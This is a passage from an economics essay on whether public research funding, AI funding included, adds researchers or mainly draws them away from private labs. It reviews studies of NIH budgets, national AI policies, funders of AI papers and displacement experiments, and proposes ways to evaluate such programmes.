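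Wilson also found slight evidence that federal grants and contracts crowd out private research. When federally funded industrial R&D in a state was 10 percent higher, company-funded R&D was about 0.5 percent lower in the next period. Moretti and colleagues found a much larger effect in the opposite direction. Their estimate deserves more weight on this point because they corrected for how governments choose what to fund, whereas Wilson included federal funding only as a control.

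Wilson said that the federal credit's effect depends on how readily research moves between countries, which he had not measured. He didn't claim that the credit is zero-sum, because moving a laboratory from New Jersey to Pennsylvania is presumably much easier than moving it to another country.

### Doubling a research budget

The annual budget of the NIH, the main American funder of biomedical research, rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. In *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) studied how this increase affected biomedical scientists, because Congress was considering similar increases for physics and engineering.

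Only a small part of the money went to higher prices. The budget rose by 76 percent after adjusting for consumer prices and by 66 percent after adjusting for the prices of biomedical research, which implies that research prices rose about 6 percent relative to consumer prices.

The money did pay for more people, but mostly junior ones. The number of postdocs, who hold temporary research posts after a doctorate, grew quickly, while the number of principal investigators, who run the laboratories, hardly changed. Much of the growth came from foreign-born postdocs, about half of whom had trained outside the United States. This is a clear gain for American research, but a gain for the world only to the extent that these scientists would otherwise have left research or done less useful work at home.

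Freeman and Van Reenen found little clear evidence that doubling the NIH budget increased scientific output. American biomedical publications kept growing at a steady rate. Jacob and Lefgren compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant between 1980 and 2000 with those who narrowly missed one, and found that winning had only a small effect on publications. Freeman and Van Reenen acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without the extra money, and that the quality of the research may have improved.

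They blame much of the trouble on the speed of the increase. Opening five laboratories at once, they argue, is probably more than five times as disruptive as opening one. A sudden expansion also trains more people than the field will need later. In a hypothetical field of 1,000 scientists where 5 percent leave each year, 50 newcomers a year keep the field the same size. Growing to 1,500 in five years takes between 150 and 170 newcomers a year. Once the field reaches 1,500, it needs only 75 a year, so more than half of the training places no longer lead to a research job.

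By 2007, the NIH budget had fallen 6.6 percent below its 2004 level after adjusting for consumer price inflation. Researchers responded by submitting more proposals. Submissions for new projects rose from 18,738 in 2003 to 22,150 in 2006, while awards fell from 4,526 to 3,612 and the success rate dropped from 24 to 16 percent. Writing the extra proposals took scientists' time away from research.

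Freeman and Van Reenen recommend raising research funding gradually towards a target share of GDP, with bridging money for laboratories when budgets tighten. They would also favour younger applicants over equally good older ones, because younger scientists have more years left to use what they learn from a project. At NIH, however, the average age of scientists receiving their first major independent grant rose from 35 in 1970 to 43 in 2005.

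### Paying for more scientists instead

Romer drew a different lesson from the shortage of researchers, arguing that for 20 years American policy had subsidised demand for scientists, through tax credits and grants to companies, and neglected supply.

Romer argues that universities respond slowly to the job market, partly because students know little about it. When his research assistant asked leading graduate programmes in science and engineering for information, none provided details of what their graduates earned, whereas seven of ten business schools included this in their application packs. Universities also have reasons to keep science courses small. They have already hired staff in other subjects, and science departments can hold down their teaching loads by marking strictly. At 21 selective universities, 54 percent of students in the mathematics courses that future scientists tend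 to take got an A or a B, compared with 85 percent in comparable English courses.

Romer proposed paying universities about $1 billion a year to produce 100,000 more science and engineering degrees, or $10,000 for each. Another $1 billion would fund 50,000 graduate fellowships of $20,000 a year, which students could take to any university. He suggested choosing some of the recipients by lottery while they were still at school, so the government could check whether they went on to study more science than those who missed out. He wanted national exams to stop universities from lowering their standards or relabelling other degrees as science.

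A defender of research subsidies could reply that the money also buys equipment, which may be easier to supply than people. Romer answered that subsidising equipment directly would be much cheaper, since it made up only 5 to 7 percent of university research spending. That percentage is a poor guide to AI, where computing power is one of the largest costs. Romer also doubted that officials can improve on the market by moving scientists to better projects, and said that even strong supporters of the subsidies hesitated to make that argument.

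The weak point in Romer's proposal is that the United States already had many doctoral graduates who couldn't find permanent research jobs. In the life sciences, the share of graduates without a permanent full-time job in science or engineering five or six years after their doctorate rose from 11 percent in 1973 to 39 percent in 1995. Romer attributes this to their having trained for university posts rather than for research in companies. If he is right, paying for more degrees won't help much unless the training matches the available work.

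### Time and spillovers

The main objection to the case for relocation is that the supply of researchers grows over time, as higher pay attracts students and people in neighbouring fields retrain. In the formula, if e rises from 0 in the first year to 2 after a decade, the proportion of posts that add a researcher rises from 0 to 69 percent.

Romer's own figures show that supply can grow substantially. American universities awarded about 12,500 doctorates in natural science and engineering in 1986 and 19,000 in 1995. The number going to US citizens rose from about 8,000 to 10,000, while the number going to foreigners doubled from 4,500 to 9,000. Romer attributes the growth to increased support for university research, which pays for graduate students to work as research assistants. A university grant therefore increases both the demand for researchers and their supply, which a company tax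 credit does much less directly.

The supply of researchers can only catch up with demand if the funding lasts. By the late 1990s the median doctorate in the life sciences took eight years. A student who started one in 1998, when the NIH doubling began, would typically have finished in 2006, after the budget had started to shrink.

Spillovers are the other part of the reply, because a study of wages or staff numbers doesn't count them. Suppose that a researcher in a public post is worth b times as much to society as one in a private lab, perhaps because the public lab publishes what it finds. With e at 0.5, the 100 posts in the earlier example cost private labs 64 researchers. Measured in private researchers, the net gain is:

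100 × b − 64

If b is 2, society gains the equivalent of 136 private researchers, although only 36 people have joined the field. The national estimates by Fieldhouse and Mertens support this reply. They found large productivity gains from non-defence research, even though any fall in private research caused by public funding would have lowered the productivity they measured.

But private labs produce spillovers too, and a public lab may have worse equipment or fewer good colleagues. If a researcher there is worth half as much as in a private lab, the same 100 posts leave society worse off by the equivalent of 14 private researchers.

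## The case that public money changes what is studied more than how much

A researcher who leaves a company for a publicly funded post may also start studying a different subject. In the calculation above, b stood for the value of a researcher in a public post relative to one in a private lab, which depends heavily on what each works on. A government that pays for research can choose the subject, so its money may do a lot of good or harm without changing the number of researchers.

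Take the extreme case in which the supply elasticity is zero and all 100 new public posts go to people from private labs. Measured in private researchers, the net gain is:

100 × b − 100 = 100 × (b − 1)

If b is 3, because the posts are in an area that companies neglect, society gains the equivalent of 200 private researchers, even though nobody has joined the field. If a programme fills 36 of its posts with newcomers but has everyone do what companies already do (b = 1), society gains the equivalent of only 36. The value of 3 is invented. If officials choose badly and b is 0.8, society loses the equivalent of 20 private researchers under the first programme.

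Supporters of this view think b is often well above 1, because firms choose research they can profit from. A tax credit therefore tends to produce more of what a firm was already doing, while a grant for a named purpose can pay for something else. *Innovation Policies and Inventors' Productivity*, by Liu, Moshirian and colleagues, points out that many governments describe their AI programmes in these terms. The 2016 American research plan emphasized long-term, high-risk work, and the 2017 Chinese plan called for exploratory research on questions without a consensus.

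Officials may know no better than the market which projects deserve more scientists, a doubt Romer raised. Firms can also undo part of the shift in what is studied by dropping a subject once the state funds it.

### National AI policies in 42 countries

Liu and colleagues tested whether government AI programmes change what inventors do. They collected almost 1.6 million AI patent applications from 2006 to 2019 and matched them to national AI policies in 42 countries. They then compared the same inventors before and after their country's first policy, and subtracted the change over the same years among inventors in countries with no policy, or none yet:

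effect = change for inventors with a policy − change for inventors without one

Comparing inventors with their own earlier records removes permanent differences in talent or national culture, and the subtraction removes worldwide trends.

Liu and colleagues call a patent novel if no other patent from the same year has closely similar text. After a policy, the share of novel patents in an inventor's output rose by 2.8 percentage points, from an average of about 26 percent. Total AI patents per inventor fell by about 9 percent relative to countries without a policy. A count weighted by citations from later patents fell by about 37.5 percent, although this estimate is only weakly distinguishable from zero.

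These falls are relative. Inventors in both groups of countries filed more AI patents over time, but the increase was smaller in the countries with a policy.

Liu and colleagues think that the policies moved inventors from safe projects to risky ones. In their data, a novel patent is about twice as likely as the average patent to be among the most-cited 0.1 percent, but it is more likely to receive no citations and takes longer to develop. Output would therefore dip while inventors explored and recover once some of the projects succeeded. By the eighth year after a policy, the number of patents in the most-cited 1 percent had recovered to above the level expected from the comparison with other countries, but the total number of patents was still below it.

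However, the eighth-year result appears to come from one country. The data end in 2019, and the earliest policy they cover is the American National Robotics Initiative of 2011, so only the United States has eighth-year data. American companies were investing heavily in AI during the 2010s, which could have produced the same recovery without the policy.

The shift towards novelty is also smaller than it looks from the change in the share of novel patents, because most of that change comes from inventors filing fewer ordinary patents. The number of novel patents rose by only 3.4 percent, while the total fell by 9 percent. On average, about 25 of every 100 AI patents in the data are novel. With these changes, those 100 patents become 91, of which about 26 are novel and 65 are ordinary, down from 75 ordinary ones before.

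A move to riskier projects also does not easily explain the fall in citations. Novel patents receive slightly more citations than others on average, so a shift towards them should have raised the average number of citations per patent, but it fell by about 30 percent. The novel patents that followed the policies may have been unusually weak. In an earlier version of the paper, *Innovation Policy and Inventors’ Productivity*, Liu and colleagues suggested that governments' limited ability to pick the best projects had made the decline worse.

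Some of their own checks also make the fall in output less certain.

| Estimated change after a national AI policy | Share of novel patents | Number of patents | Citation-weighted patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI patents, main estimate | +2.8 points | −9% | −37.5% |
| AI patents, allowing for GDP per person | +2.0 points | −6% | −18% |
| AI patents, different statistical method | +1.0 point | 0% | −16% |
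| Non-AI patents | not tested | −9% | −33% |

The most awkward result is that the estimated falls in non-AI patents are about as large as those in AI patents, though an AI policy should affect non-AI patents much less. The falls in non-AI patents are not statistically distinguishable from zero, and Liu and colleagues describe them as much smaller than the falls in AI patents, but their figures don't support that description. They also argue that a slowdown in AI could spread to other fields that use it, but it would be surprising if it spread at nearly full strength. A simpler explanation is that patenting of every kind grew more slowly in the countries that adopted AI policies, for reasons unrelated to AI.

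The evidence on novelty has held up better. The share of novel AI patents rose in all three versions, though only weakly in the third. But without a test of novelty in non-AI patents, a general change in patenting could explain that result too.

The data also includes policies whose main purpose isn't to fund research. Norway's first policy in the data is a law on testing self-driving vehicles, and Canada's is a directive on automated decision-making. When Liu and colleagues looked at types of policy separately, financial support raised the novel share by 2.4 points and reduced the number of patents by about 9 percent. Legal and ethical guidance lowered the novel share by 2.3 points and reduced the number of patents by about 8 percent. Governments often introduce funding and rules together, so these estimates can't cleanly separate their effects.

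Patents also miss much AI research. Liu and colleagues note that modern language models grew out of a published paper on the transformer, the design those models use. A scientist who used a grant for such research instead of patentable engineering would look less productive in their data. Only about 3 percent of the American patents have machine learning as their main category, while about a third are in planning and control. Inventors in the comparison countries may also benefit from research that another country's policy paid for, which would exaggerate the relative fall.

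American patents offer more direct evidence because inventors must disclose any government funding in them. AI patents with such funding were 17.6 percentage points more likely to be novel than other AI patents of the same technical class and year. They were less likely to go uncited, but only about half as likely to be among the most-cited 1 percent. American agencies seem to have paid for unusual work with fairly dependable results, rather than the long shots that official plans describe. But the agencies may have chosen inventors who were already doing unusual work.

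### Funders and the content of AI papers

Research papers cover some of what patents miss, and many name their funders. Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026), in *Open Science, Closed Models*, studied 104,226 papers from 2018 to 2025 that cite foundation models, large AI models that people can adapt to many tasks. They used language models to read the acknowledgements and to sort the papers by whether they only mention a foundation model, use one as it is, or extend one, for example by training it further.

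Papers with only public funding were 4.7 percentage points more likely to extend a model than papers with no identified funder, and 5.8 points more likely to use one unchanged. For papers with only private funding, which here includes charitable foundations, the figures were 6.3 and 2.9 points. Publicly funded papers were also 5 points more likely to work with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, while private funding made no detectable difference to the use of these models.

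The form of support seemed to matter as well as its source. Papers whose authors had received credits for a company's cloud computing or AI models were 3.8 points less likely to work with open-weight models, and no more likely to use or extend any model. Papers with donated hardware or supercomputer time were 1.1 points more likely to extend a model and 1.1 points more likely to work with an open-weight one. If the support caused these differences, the computing support that companies have pledged to the Genesis Mission could lead to different research depending on how much of it comes as credits.

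There are reasons to doubt that condition. Credits from OpenAI pay for OpenAI's models, most of which nobody can download, so part of the result is true almost by definition. Only 940 papers acknowledged credits, and the difference shrinks to 1.1 points and loses statistical significance among papers whose authors' countries are known. The finding on public money and open models is more robust, at 3.3 points in the same group. But scientists who already want to build on a model may look for private money, and Trišović and Sivaloganathan present all their results as associations. Because every paper in the sample cites a foundation model, the study also can't show whether public money draws scientists towards AI or away from it.

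In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues (2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Technology companies funded about 10 percent of the papers published between 2018 and 2022. Those papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers with no acknowledged funding. Companies may well fund researchers who are already prominent, so the funding may not have caused the difference.

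Gnewuch and colleagues found only small differences between the work cited by company-funded AI papers and by other AI papers. The differences should be larger if companies steered AI research strongly. Company-funded papers directed 77 percent of their citations to their ten most-cited fields, compared with 75 percent for papers with public or non-profit funding and 72 percent for the rest. Company-funded papers cited more linguistics, while the public and non-profit group cited more theory. The work cited by company-funded papers was 4.8 years old on average, compared with 4.9 years for the public and non-profit group. Company-funded papers cited one another more than other papers cited them, but this tendency to cite within the group was even stronger in the other two groups.

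However, broad citation fields could hide large differences in the questions researchers ask. A paper on making a language model more capable and one on finding its dangerous behaviour may cite much the same computer science.

Acknowledgements are also an imperfect guide to funding. Company researchers have little reason to thank their employer for salaries and chips, so some papers from the richest labs probably count as unfunded in both studies. Neither study can show whether funders changed scientists' plans or chose scientists whose plans already suited them.

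### The price of a new topic

A study of American biomedical research comes closer to making that distinction. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) examined NIH calls for proposals, each of which set aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children.

Myers first asked whether the scientists who won these grants did research they would not otherwise have done. Comparing all winners with all losers would be misleading, because the winners' proposals were probably better. The NIH's funding process, described in his online appendix, helps with this problem. Panels judge applications by scientific field, but the applications then compete for money within institutes that mostly cover particular diseases. So two equally good proposals can have different chances if one institute has more money that year.

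In *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), an article about the study, Myers reports that winners published more than comparable losers and that their papers were closer to the topic the NIH had asked for. Both effects faded after four to five years, so the money changed what these scientists studied mostly while it lasted.

He then estimated how much money it takes to make a scientist change topic. For each call, he knew the sum on offer, how similar the topic was to a scientist's earlier papers, and whether the scientist applied. In simplified form, a scientist applies if:

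chance of winning × value of the grant > cost of applying + cost of changing topic

If scientists regularly ignore large sums for unfamiliar topics but apply for small sums close to their own work, they must need a large incentive to change topic. Myers estimated that a scientist would have to expect roughly $4 million to make a 30 percent change in research direction, measured by how much the new project differs from earlier work. Changes of that size are common in his data, but the sum is much larger than any of the NIH's usual grants. According to an abstract of the 2018 draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a fairly small change would require an extra $1 million a year, four times the normal funding.

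Not all of the $4 million would be wasted, because a grant also pays for research. Myers found that targeted grants may attract more productive scientists, whose better work could be worth more than the extra cost.

It is harder for a funder to influence who applies. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that scientists' decisions to apply depended much more on how closely a grant matched their earlier work than on the money available. Targeted grants therefore appeal most to scientists who need to change their research least, some of whom would have done similar work anyway. A funder can fill a programme cheaply with these scientists or pay much more to bring in outsiders, and the number of grants awarded would look the same either way.

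AI researchers may find it easier to change subjects than biomedical scientists, whose long training ties many of them to a narrow speciality. A programmer who has trained image models can probably learn to study language models faster than a cancer biologist can become a neuroscientist. But an AI researcher who leaves a company for publicly funded work may have to give up a much higher salary and better access to chips. Students have less earlier work to abandon, so funding doctorates in a neglected subject should cost less per person than persuading established researchers to switch, for example from capabilities to safety research.

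## How to measure the total when unfunded labs are affected too

Evaluators usually estimate the effect of a grant by comparing labs that received one with similar labs that didn't. This works only if a grant to one lab has no effect on any other lab, which statisticians call the *stable unit treatment value assumption*. The assumption is very unlikely to be true in a small field, where labs hire each other's staff and read each other's papers.

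Suppose a government funds ten AI labs and turns down ten others. Each lab has 100 researchers and would have stayed that size without the programme. A year later, the funded labs have 110 researchers each and the unfunded labs have 94, because 60 of the 100 new recruits came from them. An evaluator who subtracts the change at unfunded labs from the change at funded labs gets 10 − (−6), a gain of 16 researchers per funded lab. This adds the unfunded labs' losses to the programme's gains when they should be subtracted. The 20 labs together grew from 2,000 researchers to 2,040, a gain of only 4 per funded lab.

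Spillovers cause the opposite error. If the unfunded labs use the funded labs' published tools to win new business and grow to 104 researchers each, the comparison shows a gain of 6 researchers per funded lab, although the total has risen by 14.

| Effect on unfunded labs | Change at each funded lab | Change at each unfunded lab | Gain the comparison reports | True gain per funded lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
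| They lose staff | +10 | −6 | 16 | 4 |
| None | +10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| They benefit from spillovers | +10 | +4 | 6 | 14 |

A better comparison group solves only part of the problem. If the 60 recruits had come from 600 labs instead of ten, each unfunded lab would have lost a tenth of a researcher on average. The comparison would show a gain of 10.1, close to the funded labs' actual gain of 10, but the total would still have risen by only 4 per funded lab. Comparing narrow winners with narrow losers, as Howell did for energy grants, can increase the error if the losers are the winners' closest rivals for staff.

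### Varying how many people or labs win

One solution is to randomise twice, first the share of applicants who receive help in each area and then which applicants receive it. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) used this design in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* to test whether job seekers in France who received help took jobs from others. The help came from private agencies, which the labour ministry began paying in 2007 to assist graduates under 30 who had been out of work for at least six months.

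The researchers sorted 235 local job markets into 47 groups of five similar areas. Within each group, they randomly chose one area where agencies would offer help to nobody, and others where they would offer it to 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of eligible job seekers. They then randomly chose who in each area would get an offer. To measure displacement, they compared employment among people who got no offer in areas with the programme and people in areas without it, because only the first group could lose jobs to people who got offers.

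Crépon and colleagues focused on 11,806 people who did not report having a job at the start. After eight months, those who had been offered help were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than those in the same areas who hadn't. Researchers running an ordinary trial would have reported this as the programme's effect. But people without an offer in those areas were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than people in areas without the programme. Compared with areas without the programme, being offered help raised the chance of a stable job by only about 0.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

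Fewer than half of those offered help accepted it. For every 1,000 people who did, Crépon and colleagues estimate that 36 found a stable job because of the programme, and that 48 of the 2,300 untreated job seekers around them failed to find one because of it. Comparing treated and untreated job seekers only within the programme areas would have put the gain at 57 jobs. Crépon and colleagues warn against taking the net loss of 12 jobs too seriously, because the margin of error includes zero. The effects on employment had disappeared after a year.

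The evidence of displacement is also less solid than it looks from these numbers. The 2.1-point loss is only weakly distinguishable from zero and comes mainly from men, which Crépon and colleagues could not fully explain. Displacement should also have been worse where more people were offered help, but they could not detect this. Eligible graduates made up only 19 percent of young job seekers on average, so raising the share of graduates offered help from 25 to 75 percent raised the share of all young job seekers offered help by less than 10 points. A trial of AI grants would have the same problem if the labs in it employed only a small part of the workforce they hire from.

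Setting the boundaries of a market is difficult too. In *Job Placement and Displacement* (2012), their slides on the experiment, Crépon and colleagues wondered whether they had defined the labour market correctly, because young graduates also compete with other job seekers. They had no data on job seekers who weren't eligible for the programme, so they may have missed some of the losses.

The method assumes that effects stay within each area. This was reasonable in France, where only 17 percent of eligible young people who found work had to move for it, but AI researchers move between cities and countries, and labs can rent computing power from distant data centres. A government could randomise by research field instead, but a robotics engineer may be able to switch to language models. If funded areas or fields draw staff from the unfunded ones used for comparison, the experiment will understate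 displacement.

The French numbers themselves shouldn't be applied to AI. Displacement was worst in depressed areas after the 2008 recession, when job seekers competed for too few jobs. In AI, labs may instead be competing for too few researchers, so displacement is likely to be worst in specialities where almost everyone qualified already has a job.

### Measuring exposure to other firms' research

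Without an experiment, economists can compare unfunded firms that are more and less exposed to subsidised firms' activities. Wilson's measure of research costs in neighbouring states worked this way. But a firm may gain ideas from another firm's research while losing customers to that firm, and a single measure of exposure captures only the net effect.

In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) measured how similar firms were in technology and, separately, in the products they sold. They could do this because firms with similar technology don't always sell similar products. Research at one firm should help another that uses the same technology in a different market, but it mostly hurts a firm that sells the same product using different technology.

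Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, explain the calculation. For each pair of firms, they compare how each firm's patents are spread across 426 technology classes. The result is 1 if the two firms have the same mix of patents and 0 if they have no classes in common. A firm with half its patents in chips and half in software, for example, has a closeness of 0.71 to a firm that patents only software. They do the same for sales across industries, then add up the research of all other firms, giving more weight to closer ones:

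knowledge exposure = sum of (closeness in technology × the other firm's R&D stock)

rivalry exposure = sum of (closeness in sales × the other firm's R&D stock)

Bloom and colleagues then estimated how each kind of exposure relates to a firm's market value, patents, productivity and own R&D. A boom in a technology could raise everyone's research and productivity together, which would look like a spillover. To correct for this, they used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which make research cheaper for some firms than for others. If states change their credits because of what they expect to happen to local industry, as Chang argued, this correction may be incomplete.

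Among American firms, Bloom and colleagues found that knowledge spillovers were much larger than losses to rivals, and that the social return to R&D was at least twice the private return. Lucking and colleagues extended the data to 2015 and increased the number of firms from 705 to 1,985. They estimated a social return of 58 percent and a private return of 14 percent. Spillovers were about as large in the 2010s as in the mid-1980s, after a temporary rise during the digital boom of 1995 to 2004.

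Bloom and colleagues also found that smaller firms' research has lower social returns, because these firms tend to work in technological niches. In the British evidence, subsidies add the most research at small firms, so the firms that respond most to public money may be those whose research helps others least.

These estimates measure lost business, but not lost staff. Firms with similar technology often want the same researchers, so the harm from poaching would partly offset the benefit from shared ideas in the measure of knowledge exposure. A study of AI labs could add a third measure:

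hiring exposure = sum of (share of a lab's past leavers who went to another lab × that lab's subsidy)

If labs with high hiring exposure shrink after a round of grants while otherwise similar labs don't, the grants have probably displaced research.

Comparing more and less exposed labs still can't reveal an effect that is the same for all of them, such as a 5 percent rise in chip rental prices caused by a subsidy. Lucking and colleagues also studied only publicly listed American firms with patents, which leaves out universities and young private companies.

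### Counting a whole field or country

A total for a whole field or country, like the national figures Fieldhouse and Mertens used, captures both effects that are the same for every lab and shifts of activity between labs. Official budget forecasts have been slower to use such evidence.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of American legislation, generally assumes that states, local governments and, to a lesser extent, private bodies cut their own investment by a third of any increase in federal investment. Gullo, Page and colleagues (2024) report in *Estimating the economic and budgetary effects of research investments* that the only studies the CBO cited for this figure in 2016 were about highways. They argue that research is different because states and localities pay for very little of it and private firms seem to respond to federal funding by spending more.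 They cite two estimates of the extra private R&D per federal dollar: about 20 cents, from Fieldhouse and Mertens, and 70 cents, from a study of several countries by Guellec and van Pottelsberghe. A federal dollar would therefore raise total research spending by $1.20 or $1.70, compared with 67 cents under the CBO's general rule.

Economists can also build a national figure from data on individual firms. Gullo and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Dyevre, who used patents to measure how exposed American firms were to research funded by each federal agency. He then used a model of the whole economy to turn differences between firms into a national effect, and estimated that the decline in federally funded R&D explains about a third of the fall in productivity growth between 1950 and 2018. That estimate depends on his model being right. Gullo and colleagues are more confident in the high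 returns that Fieldhouse and Mertens found because Dyevre found similar returns with a different method.

Anyone using national totals has to know what the total would have been without the programme, which is especially hard in AI. In the example above, the programme adds 40 researchers to a field of 2,000, or 2 percent. If the field normally grows between 15 and 25 percent a year, nobody could detect the extra 2 percent from one year's growth.

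Using another country as the comparison can repeat the original error on a larger scale. If British grants attract researchers from Canada, Britain's total rises and Canada's falls, so the gap between them exaggerates how much the grants added worldwide.

### Tracing hires and prices

Evaluators can also ask where each new recruit came from. In the example, 60 of the funded labs' 100 recruits would have come from the unfunded labs and 40 from outside the field, which gives the correct total increase of 40.

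Surveying the funded labs' recruits gives the right total only if the 40 from outside AI research would otherwise have stayed outside it and the unfunded labs don't replace the people they lose. A recruit from a bank, for example, may have been about to join another AI lab. And if the unfunded labs replace 20 of the 60 people they lose with people new to the field, the total rises by 60, but the survey still shows 40. Evaluators therefore have to track the resulting vacancies as well as the recruits, ideally until a lab fills each one with someone new to the field or leaves it empty.

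Salaries and chip rental prices can show effects on labs that nobody is tracking. If a scheme rents machines that other labs were using, the rental price should rise until some labs use less. But steady salaries or prices aren't good evidence that nothing has moved between labs. The earlier calculation showed that a small programme can fill all its posts from private labs while barely raising pay.

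Prices are more informative when a programme is large and sudden, especially if there are unaffected specialities or types of chip for comparison. Evaluators should compare pay for the same kind of job, because a lab that loses senior staff and hires graduates may have a lower average salary even though pay has risen for every job. They should also ask labs what they pay for computing, since advertised rental prices may not reflect long contracts or machines that the labs own.

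### A trial for a national compute scheme

An evaluator could combine these methods to study a national scheme that gives AI labs free computing time. Suppose 300 labs apply and the government can support 100. Reviewers choose 40 clear winners and reject 140 applications, which leaves 120 labs of similar quality competing for 60 places.

The evaluators sort these 120 labs into 12 groups of ten, putting labs that tend to hire from each other in the same group. They then hold a lottery to decide which four groups have no winners, which four have ten, and which four have five, filling the 60 places. A second lottery picks the five winners in each of the last four groups. Labs in every group should compete with similar numbers of the 40 clear winners, so that those awards affect the groups about equally.

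Comparing winners with losers in the half-funded groups gives the usual estimate, which is wrong if funding also affects the losers. Comparing those losers with labs in the unfunded groups shows how much the losers lost to the winners or gained from them. In a group of five winners and five losers, if each winner gained 10 researchers and each loser lost 6, the first comparison would give an effect of 16 per winner, but the group would have grown by 20, or 4 per winner. The fully funded groups show whether the gains shrink when every lab in a market receives support.

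Twelve groups are far fewer than the 235 areas in France, so the trial would detect only large effects unless the government repeated it over several funding rounds. Labs in the unfunded groups may also object that they never had a chance. The government could promise them places a year later, but they might then put off buying their own computing time, which would make the scheme appear to add more than it did.

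Much of the useful data has to come from before the awards, when nobody knows who will win. For at least the previous two years, the evaluators need each lab's:

- staff numbers, pay, vacancies and recruits' previous employers
- computing use, including who supplied it, what it cost and how long jobs waited
- other funding
- research topics, so that a move from capabilities to safety research doesn't go unnoticed

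Evaluators should also ask what each lab plans to buy if it loses. Applicants have a reason to say they'd buy nothing, so evaluators should check these answers against what the losers later do. If losing labs typically buy 30 percent of the computing time they asked for, roughly 30 percent of the winners' free computing time may be deadweight. The losers in the unfunded groups are the best guide, because the winners have affected them less.

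Applicants should agree in advance to let evaluators use their payroll and tax records. Labs that are denied funding have little reason to keep answering surveys, and the ones that shrink or close may be the first to stop. Crépon and colleagues had to rely on surveys because confidentiality rules prevented them from linking their experiment to such records.

The evaluators also need to follow groups outside the lottery. These include companies that didn't apply but often lose staff to the winners, other users of the public machines who may now wait longer, and labs that build on the winners' published code. The evaluators could use papers and public career profiles to roughly count the researchers who leave foreign labs. Without that count, the trial can measure the effect on national research but not on the world's. The evaluators should keep collecting data after the free computing time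 runs out, because labs may then lay off the people they hired.

Even this trial would not detect a rise in chip prices that affected all 12 groups equally, so the evaluators would also need to monitor chip prices and national totals.

None of the AI studies described so far is an evaluation of this kind, though an AI funding programme may have published one. Liu and colleagues' study of national AI policies didn't separate out effects on inventors in other countries, and the two studies of AI papers didn't measure what happened to labs that received no funding.

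## How far the number of AI researchers responds to money

Until a government runs a trial like that, the best guide to how many new posts add a researcher rather than move one is the supply elasticity, which measures how much the number of researchers rises with pay. It depends on how long people have had to respond. Within months, a lab can hire only people who can already do the work. Over a few years, programmers and physicists can retrain and foreign researchers can immigrate. Universities need about a decade to train many more people to doctoral level in response to higher pay.

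The most detailed figures on AI pay come from the United States. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) links research papers to employment records at the US Census Bureau and follows 42,000 people who published mainly on AI, from 2001 to 2021. About 7,500 of them worked in industry (any employer outside universities) in the first decade and 18,000 in the second. Average industry pay rose about 30 percent after inflation, from $120,000 to $158,000 for men and from $88,000 to $113,000 for women.

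If higher pay had caused all of that growth, the supply elasticity would be about 3. For changes this large, the usual method is to divide logarithms:

ln(18,000 / 7,500) / ln(1.3) = 0.88 / 0.26 ≈ 3.3

The true figure is probably lower than 3. Some of the extra people were already in the field at universities. Others would have joined at the old pay, because AI became far more exciting after neural networks began to recognise images well in 2012. The typical researcher in industry also got younger, so pay for the same job probably rose by more than 30 percent. The data also miss people at secretive companies who never publish, which makes the estimate too low. Still, 3 looks like a rough upper limit on how strongly the number of researchers responds to a decade of rising pay.

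### Hiring this year

A lab that wants to hire 100 researchers within a few months has to find most of them at other labs. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) show how closely employers watch the same people in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*. They studied 18,000 authors who first submitted a paper to ICLR, a leading AI conference, between 2017 and 2020. ICLR publishes referees' scores even for rejected papers, so they could compare accepted authors with rejected ones whose papers had scored about as well.

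Having a paper accepted at a conference raised an author's chance of moving to one of six big technology companies by about 3 percentage points within a year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the following two years. The effect was largest for students and postdocs. Employers use acceptances to choose which existing researchers to pursue, so acceptances don't add to the number of researchers. A public lab that starts recruiting will pursue many of the same people.

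The short-run elasticity is probably above zero, because some engineers at banks and software companies could do useful AI work almost immediately. But it is unlikely to be much above 0.1.

### Retraining and immigration

Over a few years, labs can draw on many more people. The United States produces 70,000 to 75,000 engineering graduates a year, and about a third take jobs outside engineering because they find them more attractive, according to Freeman and Salzman's *Engineering in a Global Economy*. That is about 24,000 people a year with much of the right mathematics. Not all of them would make good AI researchers, but labs could train quite a few to build datasets or keep computing clusters running.

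Petroleum engineering shows how quickly students can respond to higher pay. After decades of little hiring, oil companies raised starting pay in the early 2000s. The number of graduates began to grow within two to three years, and by 2012 it was five times its level in 2005–06. A fivefold rise is easier in a small speciality, and a first degree takes much less time than a doctorate. Even so, the rise suggests that students pay attention to salaries and that universities can expand.

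Immigration can add researchers even faster, but the government decides how much to allow. Freeman and Salzman describe the supply of foreign workers on H-1B visas, America's main temporary visa for skilled staff, as highly responsive to pay. However, federal rules limit the number that companies can recruit. Once such a limit is reached, higher pay affects which foreign workers come but not how many.

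In the data from Akcigit and colleagues, American industry gained 10,500 researchers between the two decades. About 4,300 were born in the United States and 6,200 abroad, including 2,300 in China and 1,200 in India. If all 6,200 had moved from AI jobs in other countries, the same crude calculation would give an elasticity of about 1.7 instead of 3.3. That estimate is too low, because many of them may have come as students and learned the field in America. Even so, a country's supply of researchers is clearly more elastic than the world's.

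### New doctorates

Miserocchi and colleagues report that American universities award about 4,000 doctorates a year in computer science and electrical engineering. Each year's graduates are few compared with the people already working in the field, so even a strong response from students changes its size slowly.

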